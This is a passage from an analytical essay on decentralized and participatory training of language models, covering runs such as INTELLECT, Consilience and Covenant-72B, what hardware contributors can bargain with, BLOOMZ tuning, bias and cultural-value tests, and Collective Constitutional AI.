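One project, Teutonic, did let contributors choose the training text. It was a competition on the Bittensor blockchain that ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, each contributor, or "miner", took the best model so far and trained it further on any text they liked.

Software then tested the new model against the current champion on identical passages. The new model won only if the test showed, with high statistical confidence, that its average prediction error was more than 0.0015 lower than the champion's. New models won 203 of the competition's 2,163 duels.

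The test passages came from a mix of 12 datasets, which the competition adjusted as the models improved. The model card doesn't identify the datasets or their languages. A miner could add Vietnamese text and still win, as long as the model also improved on this mix, so contributors had more freedom here than in any of the other runs. But if the mix contained no Vietnamese, the extra text probably wouldn't have helped the miner win, and later winners would have had no reason to preserve what the model had learned from it.

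The weighted sum still matters in such a competition, but it now describes the test. Whoever sets the shares of the 12 datasets decides which improvements count, and the miners compete to supply them. The test measures only prediction error, so when two models predict equally well but lean in different directions, the miner's choice of text could determine which way each one leans. This gives outsiders a real chance to influence the model, but only the miner who wins next has that influence, not the contributors as a group.

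### Generating answers for INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's next large project, which divided the work differently. The project trained a reasoning model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Anyone could contribute a machine to make the attempts, but only Prime Intellect's own trusted machines calculated changes to the weights.

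A contributor's machine downloaded the latest model and checked that the file was intact. Its software picked questions with a fixed formula based on the machine's cryptographic address, the training step and the number of submissions the machine had already made for that step. The model answered the questions, and an automatic checker scored the answers. It checked mathematics solutions symbolically and ran code against tests. Validators checked that the machine had used the right model and questions, and the trusted machines trained on the answers that passed.

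Jaghouar and colleagues fixed the questions this way so that contributors could not pick easy ones or reuse old ones. The same rule would also stop a contributor from having the model practise on mathematics problems written in Vietnamese.

The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. In simplified form, each answer gets an advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the average score in the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem, and two are correct. Correct answers score 1 and the rest 0, so the average is 0.25. The two correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, while the other six get −0.25 and become less likely.

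All honest contributors run the same model on questions they did not choose, so replacing one machine's owner with another does not change the expected update. The same was true in INTELLECT-1.

Changing the scoring rule, by contrast, can reverse an answer's effect on training. Suppose the coordinator decides that only correct answers with short working deserve a point, and one of the two correct answers is long. The average score falls to 0.125, and the long answer's advantage drops from 0.75 to −0.125. The software now trains the model away from that answer, although the contributors have done the same work. INTELLECT-2's actual rule included a reward for length as well as correctness.

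Mathematics and programming leave little room for disagreement about what is correct. But whoever wrote a scoring rule for answers about immigration, or for refusing a dangerous request, would have to decide which answers are better, and would therefore be setting the model's values directly. Hardware contributors would supply the answers but have no part in judging them.

### How large the open runs have become

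In late 2026, Covenant-72B was still the largest known training run, by total compute, that anyone with suitable hardware could join. The table gives compute estimates for the main decentralized runs, using C = 6ND, the rule of thumb that BigScience used for BLOOM.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Calculations (× 10²²) | Who supplied the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 | 30 approved providers |
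| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 29 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 48 | At least 70 participants, without approval |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 | 330 nodes, without approval |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 0.0011 trillion | 0.07 | The organizer, from several providers |

The figure for Consilience covers only the first run, which Lidin and colleagues used in their comparison. Nous had planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and slightly more than BLOOM, whose figure is between 32 and 42 on the same scale.

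Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, and Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet. But Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped training after about two days to save money, when it had used about 1/700 of the computation used for Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos rented all 48 processors itself and listed admitting outside contributors as a later step.

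Pluralis-8B had many more contributors than Covenant-72B, mostly because its participants could use consumer graphics cards. Each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. The system counted at most 20 updates per round, so in a full round each participant supplied about a twentieth of the combined update. Lidin and colleagues had chosen all the training text. It consisted of web pages from DCLM until a short final phase, which added instructions, code and mathematics.

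The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a little old-fashioned by 2026. Covenant-72B has already lost its lead among openly trained models to Teutonic-I, which has only 8.6 billion weights. In a comparison published by Dendrite Holdings, Teutonic-I averages 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

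The Teutonic team has also prepared a successor with 110 billion weights. According to *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, the model card greyAll posted, the weights are still random because the model has not yet been trained on any text.

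## What hardware contributors can bargain with

People who lend hardware do not choose the training text, but they can bargain because the organizer needs machines and they can withdraw theirs or move them to another run. Some projects have also promised contributors a share in the model. If the organizer publishes the weights, contributors can retrain a copy to suit themselves.

### Withdrawing a machine

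How much a withdrawal hurts depends on how much hardware the run loses and cannot replace. If that share is u, the rest of the run takes longer by

extra time = remaining time × u / (1 − u).

INTELLECT-1 ran for 43 days. If it had used 14 equal nodes throughout and one owner had left on the first day, u would have been 1/14 and training would have taken about three days longer. That delay would have given Prime Intellect little reason to change the corpus. If one owner had supplied half the hardware and withdrawn it on the first day, u would have been 1/2 and the run would have taken another 43 days, so that owner could have asked for a lot in return for staying. But if Prime Intellect had replaced four fifths of the missing machines, u would have fallen to 1/10 and the delay to about five days.

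Timing matters too. With only a tenth of the training left, losing half the hardware would have added about four days.

Small contributors are usually easy to replace. The network that trained Pluralis-8B depended so little on any particular machine that it turned newcomers away when it was full and kept no waiting list, according to Pluralis' *Startup sequence*. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* explains that Nous Research trained this chatbot model once with its usual centralized method and then again on 24 Psyche nodes. If all 24 had left, Nous would still have had the first version.

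Large suppliers are in a better position to bargain. Nous Research's first public test, a 15-billion-weight model trained in 2024, ran on computing power from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* reports that the failure of individual nodes did not affect that run. Losing everything that one of the five supplied could have affected it.

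Owners of single machines can get the same leverage by leaving together, since seven of the 14 equal nodes are half the hardware. On Psyche, fewer than half might be enough, because the software pauses a run when too few clients remain. If the minimum were ten, five departures out of 14 would stop training until somebody else joined.

However, no one can tell from a departure alone whether the owner objected to the model's values. Nous Research designed Psyche so that owners could leave at short notice for what it calls "more lucrative opportunities", so when a machine disappears, the obvious explanation is that its owner found better-paid work for it. The coordinator can't distinguish an owner who left over the lack of Vietnamese text from one whose power went out.

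To bargain by threatening to leave, the owners would have to agree on a demand, announce it and be willing to leave if the organizer refused. Hirschman thought a credible threat of exit could strengthen voice in this way. But the owners may know each other only by pseudonyms, and each has a reason to let the others take the risk. Owners who keep their machines running lose no income, and if the threat works, the model is trained on Vietnamese anyway.

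Even a real shortage of hardware does not have to change the training data. When too few participants joined Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues changed only the training schedule.

### Choosing or starting a run

An owner who moves a machine to a different run sends a somewhat clearer message than one who just leaves. On Psyche's test network, nodes could take part in any run. If one run included Vietnamese and another did not, owners could give the first more computing power by joining it. This only works if someone offers a run that owners prefer.

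Whoever creates a run has influence that ordinary contributors lack. They need a model design that the software supports, a corpus, and enough hardware owners willing to train on that corpus. They can keep the corpus on their own server and send passages to clients as needed, or have each client keep a copy. They also choose the settings, such as the minimum number of clients.

In principle, Psyche offers this power to people outside Nous. The early 2025 announcement said that "any participant or a subset of trusted actors" could train models, but it told people who wanted to train one on Psyche to contact Nous. A group that did not want to go through Nous could copy the open-source code and set up a separate network, but it would have to find its own machines.

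The models that came out of Psyche in 2025 suggest that few outsiders got that far. The Psyche Foundation, a non-profit that publishes the network's models on Hugging Face, listed 13 of them in the weeks after Consilience ended. Each was a starting point for training, a version of Consilience or a small experiment for Nous's next models. The foundation is not much of a check on the company either, since its four listed members included Nous's chief scientist, Bowen Peng, and its chief technology officer, Jeffrey Quesnelle.

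Starting a very small run is much easier. *DaisyChain-Web* lets people train a tiny language model from scratch by opening a web page on several devices. Devices on the same network join automatically. The person who created the group is the coordinator and approves any other devices, but the model is too small to be of much use.

### How Consilience ended

Nous planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens but stopped long before that. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* said that the run had shown the method worked, and that the company was now "moving from provability to performance" with several new models.

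The announcement does not give the number of tokens Consilience had reached. Lidin and colleagues counted 1.2 trillion for the first run, which is 6% of the plan. The Psyche Foundation's page lists three sets of weights for the 40-billion-weight model, the last updated on 14 August 2025, so training continued or restarted after that count. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest decentralized runs, including Consilience, at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ calculations. Using C = 6ND, the top of that range would mean 2.5 trillion tokens for a model of this size. Consilience therefore completed at most about an eighth of its planned training.

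Nous had good reasons to stop, since open models were improving quickly and a half-trained model from 2025 would have been of little use by the time it was finished. But Nous also changed what the network was for. It had wanted Consilience to represent human writing in general, even if that meant lower benchmark scores. The new phase began with experiments to find the best data mixture for future models, drawing on FineWeb-Edu, collections of code and mathematics, and a quality-filtered version of FineWeb-2. Contributors who had lent machines because they liked the first aim would now be helping with a different aim if they stayed.

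The announcement doesn't mention asking contributors. They could have raised the matter on Nous Research's public forum, where Nous opened a thread called "Psyche's Next Training Run" in March 2025. The forum's *Psyche Network Training Runs* page still showed no replies to it in 2026. A thread from October 2025, "Psyche - Future Directions", had none either. By comparison, the forum index shows four replies to someone who was building a computer around a consumer graphics card and asked about the odds of being able to contribute "in some meaningful way". Contributors may have discussed the network's direction in chat channels instead, but the forum shows no evidence that they influenced it.

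Nous says that programs on the Solana blockchain coordinate Psyche's runs "with no human intermediary". This is true of the work inside a run, such as admitting clients and assigning passages. But people at Nous decided to start Consilience, chose its training data and decided when it should end.

### Promises of ownership

When it launched in April 2024, Prime Intellect promised that anyone would be able to contribute computing power, money or code to open models and "share in their ownership and benefits". The company planned to gather hardware from many suppliers, then write software for distributed training, then train open models, and finally create a protocol for owning models collectively.

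Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 before introducing collective ownership, which was still the fourth and last part of its plan when the founders later appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, members of the public could contribute only by paying the company about $20 an hour to rent processors through its platform. In return they got a public acknowledgement and a model under Apache 2.0, which gave them the same rights as someone who had contributed nothing.

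By 2026 Prime Intellect had become a more conventional business. Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, describes it as a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI hardware, and reports that investors valued it at $1 billion in July. It had trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to its two decentralized models, in a centralized setting. Shareholders have a stake in the company's success, but lending a node to INTELLECT-1 did not make anyone a shareholder. Nous also raised $50 million from outside investors in April 2025, in a round led by the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

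Prime Intellect's newer business lets outsiders control training if they pay. The company's *Create dedicated run* describes how a customer can start a training run and pay for each processor by the hour, at a price fixed for the length of the run. A Vietnamese newspaper could use such a service to train a model on its own archive without having to persuade anyone. The hardware's owner supplies the processors and leaves the decisions to the customer.

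CrowdGPT, a volunteer project from 2026, revives the idea of ownership. Its makers say the model will belong to the people who contribute to it. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* describes the first version, which has about 658 million weights. These were all random when the project published them, and volunteers are supposed to train the model on their own computers.

Owning something usually means being able to use it, keep others from using it, earn money from it and decide what happens to it. CrowdGPT releases its model under the MIT licence, which lets everyone use, change and sell it. Volunteers therefore own the model in roughly the same sense as everyone else does. They cannot stop a company from selling it or claim part of the proceeds, and the model card has no rules for sharing income or voting on decisions.

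Before anyone could contribute, the project had also fixed the model's design and adopted the token vocabulary of Qwen3, a Chinese family of open models. A vocabulary can break some languages' words into more pieces, so that training on those languages takes more compute. Changing the vocabulary later would mean starting again from random weights, so a volunteer who joins halfway through and finds that it handles Yoruba badly will have a hard time persuading the others to switch.

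### Voting with tokens

Ownership could give contributors more influence if it came with votes. Blockchain projects often use a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, in which members vote with digital tokens and software carries out the result. (These tokens are units of a cryptocurrency, not the pieces of text a model reads.) A training network could give its contributors tokens for their work and let them vote on the next corpus.

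Votes suit decisions that organizers make once, well before training, and that people disagree about because they want different things. Examples are the languages in the corpus, the requests a model should refuse and the terms of its licence. These decisions also affect a model's values most. Other training decisions would not suit a vote. Software adjusts the weights every few seconds or minutes, which is too often to hold a ballot on each adjustment. Engineering choices such as the size of those adjustments have measurable results, so a test is a better way to settle them.

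Token voting gives wealthier participants more power. Suppose a network issues one token for each hour of work by a standard node, and each token carries one vote. An owner with half the hardware gets half the votes and needs only one ally to win every time. If people can trade the tokens, an investor who has never lent a machine can buy a majority. A hobbyist with one graphics card has almost no leverage, whether by voting or by threatening to leave.

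Under other counting rules, a holder can gain votes by opening more accounts. A network could give each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens, so that 100 tokens bring ten votes. But a holder who splits those tokens evenly among 100 accounts gets one vote from each, or 100 in total, as many as one vote per token would give. Giving each person a single vote fails for the same reason unless the network checks who people are, which projects that admit anonymous machines have mostly chosen not to do.

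Giving every hardware contributor an equal vote would still leave out most of the people a model affects. A vote among the owners of the data-centre chips used to train Covenant-72B would represent companies and wealthy enthusiasts but very few Yoruba speakers.

A blockchain can help with the narrower problem of verifying what a network did. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that such systems aim to guarantee that a program runs as written, and that related tools can prove where a piece of data came from. Neither can show that the data is accurate. A network might likewise prove to its contributors that it had trained on the corpus they voted for, but this would not show that the corpus was good or that the electorate was fair.

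Allen and colleagues call decentralized governance an appealing idea that has "yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community". They also warn that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralized in name only.

### Copying and retraining the weights

Contributors who lose an argument can still take the published weights and train them further, which programmers call forking. They can train the new version on different text or to follow different rules without needing anyone's approval.

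Forking often takes much less computation than starting again, depending on what the new group wants to do. If some of Consilience's contributors had decided to finish the original plan, they would have had 18.8 trillion tokens to go, requiring about nine times as much computation as all of Covenant-72B's training. If they had only wanted better Vietnamese, they might have trained the existing weights on another 10 billion tokens of Vietnamese text, which would have taken less than a hundredth of the computation already used in the first run.

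In 2022, the company Together further trained GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on scattered hardware linked by slow internet connections. The Decoder's *GPT-JT is an open source GPT-3 alternative with a decentralized approach* reports that the resulting model, GPT-JT, came second in a text classification test, just behind an OpenAI model almost 30 times its size. BLOOM finished in the lower half of the ranking. Jack Clark, who writes the *Import AI* newsletter, called GPT-JT an "attack on the political economy of AI" because it suggested that groups could pool their computers instead of depending on a few companies with large data centres.

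The right to fork a model comes from its licence and published weights, so people who lent hardware have no more claim to it than anyone else. A fork also leaves the original unchanged. If most people keep using the organizer's version, they will see none of the fork's changes, and the organizer has little reason to worry. A threat to fork carries more weight when the people making it would take a large share of the machines or users with them.

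An organizer can also prevent forking. Under Pluralis's design, contributors could take away only a fragment of the model, which is useless without the rest. They could fork the model only if the company published the weights.

### Many runs instead of one vote

Defenders of decentralized training could reply that it should not be judged by whether contributors get a vote within a run. Such a vote still produces only one model, which the losing side has to live with. If shared hardware makes training cheap enough, the losing side can train its own. There would then be many models with different values, and nobody would need to agree on a single corpus. Nous makes a version of this argument. It hopes researchers will test many ideas in parallel on Psyche and that the network will then give more computing power to the promising ones.

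This is an advantage for minorities. Bengali speakers would probably never have won a vote to make Bengali the main language of a large international model. In 2021, however, about 40 volunteers trained a Bengali model called sahajBERT on 91 devices, many of them free or borrowed. Some of the volunteers were Bengali speakers from an online community called Neuropark. On two Bengali language tasks, the model did about as well as much larger multilingual ones. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021), by Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, describes the project. Thomas Wolf, who was setting up BigScience at about the same time, was a co-author.

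The training text came from Bengali Wikipedia and the Bengali part of OSCAR, the web collection that BigScience also used, so the speakers did not assemble it. The software sent it to whichever devices were online. Choosing to train a Bengali model was the important decision, and it helped Bengali speakers more than adjusting an English model's training mix could have. We can learn little about political or moral values from sahajBERT because it was built to analyse text and fill in missing words rather than answer questions.

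*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a report from the Decentralization Research Center, argues that community models can be worth having without competing with the largest ones. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study such projects for the report. They accept that frontier training remains concentrated in a few companies, but they found working alternatives for nearly everything else except making chips. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest centralized ones. The computation used in decentralized runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the centralized ones, but Epoch AI did not expect decentralized runs to catch up this decade.

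It is less clear that shared hardware is cheap. Allen and colleagues say the field has concentrated on showing that decentralized training is possible and still needs rigorous cost comparisons with centralized training. A group also needs engineers and a corpus, which pooling graphics cards does not provide.

The new runs have also used similar data so far. Nous used FineWeb-Edu, the main source for INTELLECT-1, in its experiments after Consilience, and DaisyChain-Web offers a sample of it to people training toy models in a browser. Judging by Ceron and colleagues' results, switching to another standard web collection might not change a model's politics much either. Organizers who all download the same few datasets will probably produce models with similar values.

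## Instruction tuning and what tests show about the models' values

BigScience's volunteers had a small part in instruction tuning. Some wrote English prompts that later helped turn BLOOM into an assistant called BLOOMZ. A company that had lent hardware for INTELLECT-1 also worked on that model's tuning, but because of its expertise rather than the loan.

### From BLOOM to BLOOMZ

The pretrained BLOOM model was poor at following instructions. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe training it on another 13 billion tokens, less than 4% of the amount used in pretraining, to produce BLOOMZ.

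The new training text came from xP3, a collection of existing datasets recast as requests and answers. Its tasks include answering questions, summarizing, translating and writing code. The software calculated the model's error only on the answers and adjusted it for length, so that a one-word answer counted as much as a long translation.

Muennighoff and colleagues built xP3 by adding 30 multilingual datasets to an older English collection, P3. Volunteers had written P3's prompts as templates. For instance, a dataset might hold thousands of sentence pairs, each labeled to show whether the first sentence implies the second. A volunteer would write a question with two gaps, and software would fill the gaps with each pair in turn.

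*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) describes an open call to the research community for prompt templates. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries took part, and the collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. BigScience's prompt engineering group provided the writing tool, which *PromptSource* (2022) describes. The workshop had more than 950 researchers at that point, so only a few per cent of them can have written templates.

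These volunteers could word their templates however they liked, as long as a fluent English speaker could understand them. But one of the paper's lead authors selected the datasets, each of which already contained the correct answers. A volunteer could choose how to ask whether one sentence implied another, but not what the model should reply.

xP3 itself was the work of a smaller group. The paper has 19 authors from 13 institutions, four of them at Hugging Face, and it gives technical reasons for their choices. The wider workshop still had some indirect influence, because the team tried to match the language proportions of ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus. Languages that volunteers had added to the corpus therefore appeared in the tuning data too. The match was imperfect. English rose from 30% to 39%, and Twi, a Ghanaian language, appears only in translation exercises, along with some others.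 BLOOMZ practised translating Twi but never practised answering a question in it.

All the prompts in xP3 are in English, even when the rest of the example is in Spanish or Hindi. The team also made a version with machine-translated prompts and used it to train a second model. On a test of judging whether one sentence implies another, the second model scored higher than the standard BLOOMZ with prompts that people had translated (43.9% against 40.4%) and lower with English prompts (49.0% against 53.0%). The few researchers who chose the language of the prompts were therefore also choosing which users the model would serve better.

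BLOOMZ's training had little to do with refusals or disputed opinions. P3's makers left out datasets with potentially harmful content, and BLOOMZ's training included no preference optimization. The clearest change in the model's manner was unintended brevity, which it learned because most of the examples were single sentences. On a programming test, it wrote 70% fewer characters than BLOOM.

### INTELLECT-1 and Arcee AI

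Prime Intellect tuned INTELLECT-1 with Arcee AI, a San Francisco company that makes language models for businesses. Jaghouar and colleagues describe three steps. The team first ran supervised fine-tuning 16 times with different settings and data. The best version used 2.4 billion tokens over three passes. The team then ran preference optimization eight times. Finally, it made 16 merges, each combining the weights of several versions into one model.

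The report names 14 datasets for the first step. Most cover general instructions, programming, mathematics or the use of software tools, and one is multilingual. It does not name the preference datasets, although Arcee AI says all its datasets are public. The stated purpose of the preference runs was to improve particular performance measures and align the model with human preferences, but the report does not say whose. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, preference training changed a model's stances only when the better and worse answers in a pair expressed different values. Because we don't know which pairs the team used, it is hard to guess whether preference training affected INTELLECT-1's values at all.

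INTELLECT-1 may have picked up some of the habits that Meta had trained into Llama, although Meta took no part in the project. Arcee used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next token, and the larger model was Meta's Llama-3.1-405B.

Arcee was therefore an outsider with real influence at an important decision point. It had also contributed 8,200 H100 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one eight-chip node for the whole training run of about 43 days. But anyone else who lent a node for that long would have contributed as much computing without getting to choose any tuning examples.

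| | BLOOMZ | INTELLECT-1-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| People behind the tuning | 19 authors from 13 institutions | Prime Intellect and Arcee AI; four people signed Arcee's account |
| Open to others | Template writing, through an open call (36 people) | No open call reported |
| Supervised training | 13 billion tokens | 2.4 billion tokens over three passes in the best run |
| Language of the examples | 46 languages, with English prompts | Mainly English, with one multilingual dataset |
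| Preference optimization | None | Eight runs |

Both teams were small relative to their projects, but BigScience's was more open. INTELLECT-2 later brought hardware owners into this stage, but Prime Intellect's rules still determined which answers earned a reward, as Jaghouar and colleagues describe.

### Testing BLOOM for stereotypes

Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM for bias in 2022 with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". They prompted BLOOM to choose the more likely or realistic sentence in each pair. A model with no preference for stereotypes should choose the stereotyped sentence about half the time.

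Over 1,677 pairs, BLOOM chose the stereotyped option 49.8% of the time in English and 50.6% in French. Among the large categories, religion had the highest figures, at 53.8% and 53.0%. That category had only 115 pairs, so the English result amounts to about four more stereotyped choices than chance would produce. Le Scao and colleagues took the overall result to suggest that BLOOM had little bias.

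However, a model that could not do the task would also score about 50%, so the result could mean either that BLOOM was even-handed or that it was bad at choosing between two sentences. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the bias test relied on prompts, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that BLOOM performed close to chance on ordinary tests of sentence completion and pronoun resolution when prompted without worked examples. Running the bias test on BLOOMZ, which was much better at such tasks, would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

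BigScience's own members had already warned about such tests. *You Reap What You Sow*, a critique by Talat, Névéol and colleagues published at the project's closing workshop in May 2022, argues that bias tests often rest on vague definitions, suit only one type of model, reflect American or British culture and are hard to validate. To illustrate cultural difference, it cites the idea that parental leave is for mothers, which is a stereotype in the United States but not in Sweden, where parents share the leave.

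Most of these objections apply to BLOOM's test. CrowS-Pairs was designed for models that fill in missing words, so the BigScience team had to adapt it for a model that continues text. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge that the checks on the original test do not automatically apply to the adapted one. The original categories came from an American agency that deals with job discrimination. The test has no category for caste, although BLOOM handles Hindi and several other Indian languages. The team had added 200 pairs based on stereotypes collected from French speakers, but English and French are only two of BLOOM's 46 languages.

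Talat and colleagues' critique did not lead BigScience to use a better test, mainly because hardly any existed. They had found that developers had tested fewer than half of 25 large language models for bias. By that standard, BigScience did better than most. Le Scao and colleagues cite the critique when discussing the limits of their results.

Several of the same researchers later helped to build *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025), a broader test that uses stereotypes collected from 37 regions and translated into 16 languages. In exploratory tests, *SHADES* found significant differences between models and between languages, so BLOOM's similar scores in English and French don't reliably predict its scores in its other 44 languages.

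*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) also shows a limit of the paired-sentence design. The researchers tried to make such pairs from the 304 stereotypes in SHADES but could use only 194 in English and 158 in Chinese. For example, changing "women" to "men" in a sentence about working women being bad mothers also requires changing "mothers".

*From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) avoids translated sentences by using 12,000 Reddit posts that people wrote in English, Spanish, French or German. It translated only the search terms used to find them. Better sentences don't solve every problem, though, because *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models which look unbiased when asked directly can still hold biased associations.

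### Comparing BLOOM with survey answers

Another way to study a model's values is to compare its output with what people in different countries say they believe. *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) did this with BLOOMZ-560M, the smallest version of BLOOMZ, which has about 1/300 as many weights as the full model. The study used the World Values Survey, which between 2017 and 2020 asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they found 19 things, such as divorce, euthanasia and tax evasion.

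For each country and topic, the researchers gave the model two statements, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". They then calculated

Δ = log p(approving statement) − log p(disapproving statement),

where p is the probability the model gives to the statement. A positive Δ means that the model finds the approving version more likely. The researchers averaged the result over five pairs of phrases and two ways of wording the sentence.

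The model's scores barely differed between countries. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the average variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and 0.004 in the model's scores, the lowest of the five models tested. On homosexuality, one of the most divisive topics, the variance was 0.209 in the survey and 0.002 in the model's scores. The model also gave homosexuality an average score of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the survey. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports the same overall figures and concludes that language models tend to compress cultural differences.

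The lack of variation is more informative than the high average, because Δ depends partly on how common the words are, and a model may score "right" higher than "wrong" whatever the topic. The survey averages are also flawed because the researchers counted people who gave no answer as 0 on a 1-to-10 scale, which makes a country look more disapproving than it is.

A second study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), tested the full-sized BLOOM. It measured the correlation between the scores of about 20 models and the results of two surveys, the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew survey of eight moral topics in 39 countries. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

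| Model | Weights | World Values Survey | Pew survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | −0.05 | Not reported |
| BLOOMZ | 560 million | Not reported | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 117 million | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Gemma | 9 billion | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 0.50 | 0.62 |

BLOOM's scores had essentially no relationship to the survey. GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019 trained mostly on English, did better, so training on 46 languages gave BLOOM no visible advantage on this test. The comparison with GPT-4o is less fair because the researchers asked it directly for a rating instead of calculating probabilities.

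BLOOMZ-560M's correlation of 0.44 is much better, but it doesn't show that the model captured cultural differences. A model can get a fairly high correlation by rating affairs as worse than contraception, as people nearly everywhere do, without capturing how Ghana differs from France. In the earlier tests, BLOOMZ-560M gave almost every country the same score.

These studies also measure only what a model predicts people in a given country believe, which is narrower than the model's own leanings. A model could predict this well and still give every user the same liberal or conservative advice. All the test sentences were in English, so the results provide little evidence of how BLOOM answers someone writing in Yoruba or Vietnamese.

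INTELLECT-1's technical report contains no comparable test of bias or cultural values. Its benchmarks mostly cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The closest is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. INTELLECT-1 scored 35.5% before tuning and 42.2% afterwards. A model could score well on TruthfulQA and still produce sexist text or lack information about moral views outside the United States.

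### Why the results cannot isolate participation

If BLOOMZ and INTELLECT-1 were given the same questions about divorce and BLOOMZ's answers were closer to opinion in Kenya, the difference could have several explanations. One is participation, since volunteers brought Swahili text into BLOOM's corpus. Others are that BLOOMZ has almost 18 times as many weights, and that INTELLECT-1 was trained on nearly three times as much text, came out two years later, and went through preference optimization and training on Llama's output. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their comparison, where size, tuning and training data all vary at once.

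Knowing who built a model is also not enough to determine its values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested Chinese models with a questionnaire on moral intuitions and questions from the World Values Survey, and found that American values persisted in them. Volunteers from 38 countries could also produce a model with mainly American views if most of the relevant training text came from American websites.

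A fair test would change only who makes the decisions. Researchers could take ten copies of one base model and give five of them to panels of volunteers and five to teams of the developer's staff. Each group would choose the same number of tuning examples in each language. The researchers would then train all ten copies in the same way and ask them questions fixed in advance, written by native speakers. The effect of participation would be

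effect = average score of the volunteers' models − average score of the staff's models.

Researchers need several volunteer groups and several staff teams because even two staff teams would make different choices. If the volunteers' models differed from the staff's models no more than the staff's models differed from one another, the test would have found no effect of participation. Researchers should also survey speakers of the languages to tell whether the volunteers moved the model towards their communities' views or only towards their own.

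The same design could test the effect of pretraining data. Training one small model on a filtered web collection and another on ROOTS would show what the volunteers' choice of sources changed. Experiments by Tice and colleagues show that such comparisons are feasible.

Testing the effect of decentralized hardware would be simpler. Nous Research already has a centralized and a decentralized version of its chatbot Hermes 4.3. If both were trained on the same examples with the same settings, researchers could ask both the same questions about values. They should find hardly any difference, because the machines' owners did not choose the training text.

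### A public vote on a model's principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment that came close to a controlled comparison. About 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a model made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots. The project adapted Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a model judges possible answers against a written list of principles and those judgements guide its training.

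Suppose a user asks whether a country should admit more refugees, and the model drafts two answers, one politely declining to discuss the subject and the other setting out both sides. A principle about avoiding offence might favour the first, while a principle about giving balanced information would favour the second. Training on thousands of such choices makes one kind of answer more likely. A public vote on the principles can therefore directly affect the model's manner and refusals, which the BLOOMZ template writers could not do.

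*C3AI* (2025) summarizes the procedure. Participants proposed and voted on guidelines for how an AI should behave. The researchers selected guidelines according to the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. The four people who did the rewriting could have changed a good deal. *C3AI* cites evidence that a few general principles make a model fairly harmless but that specific ones are better at steering its finer behaviour. Merging several specific public demands into one general principle could therefore weaken them.

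Huang and colleagues compared this model with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed about as well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the public model's performance "equivalent, or even superior". These two models differed mainly in their principles, so comparing them gives better evidence about participation than any comparison of BLOOM with INTELLECT-1. However, the study used only one public panel and one company's list of principles, and another thousand people might have produced a different result.

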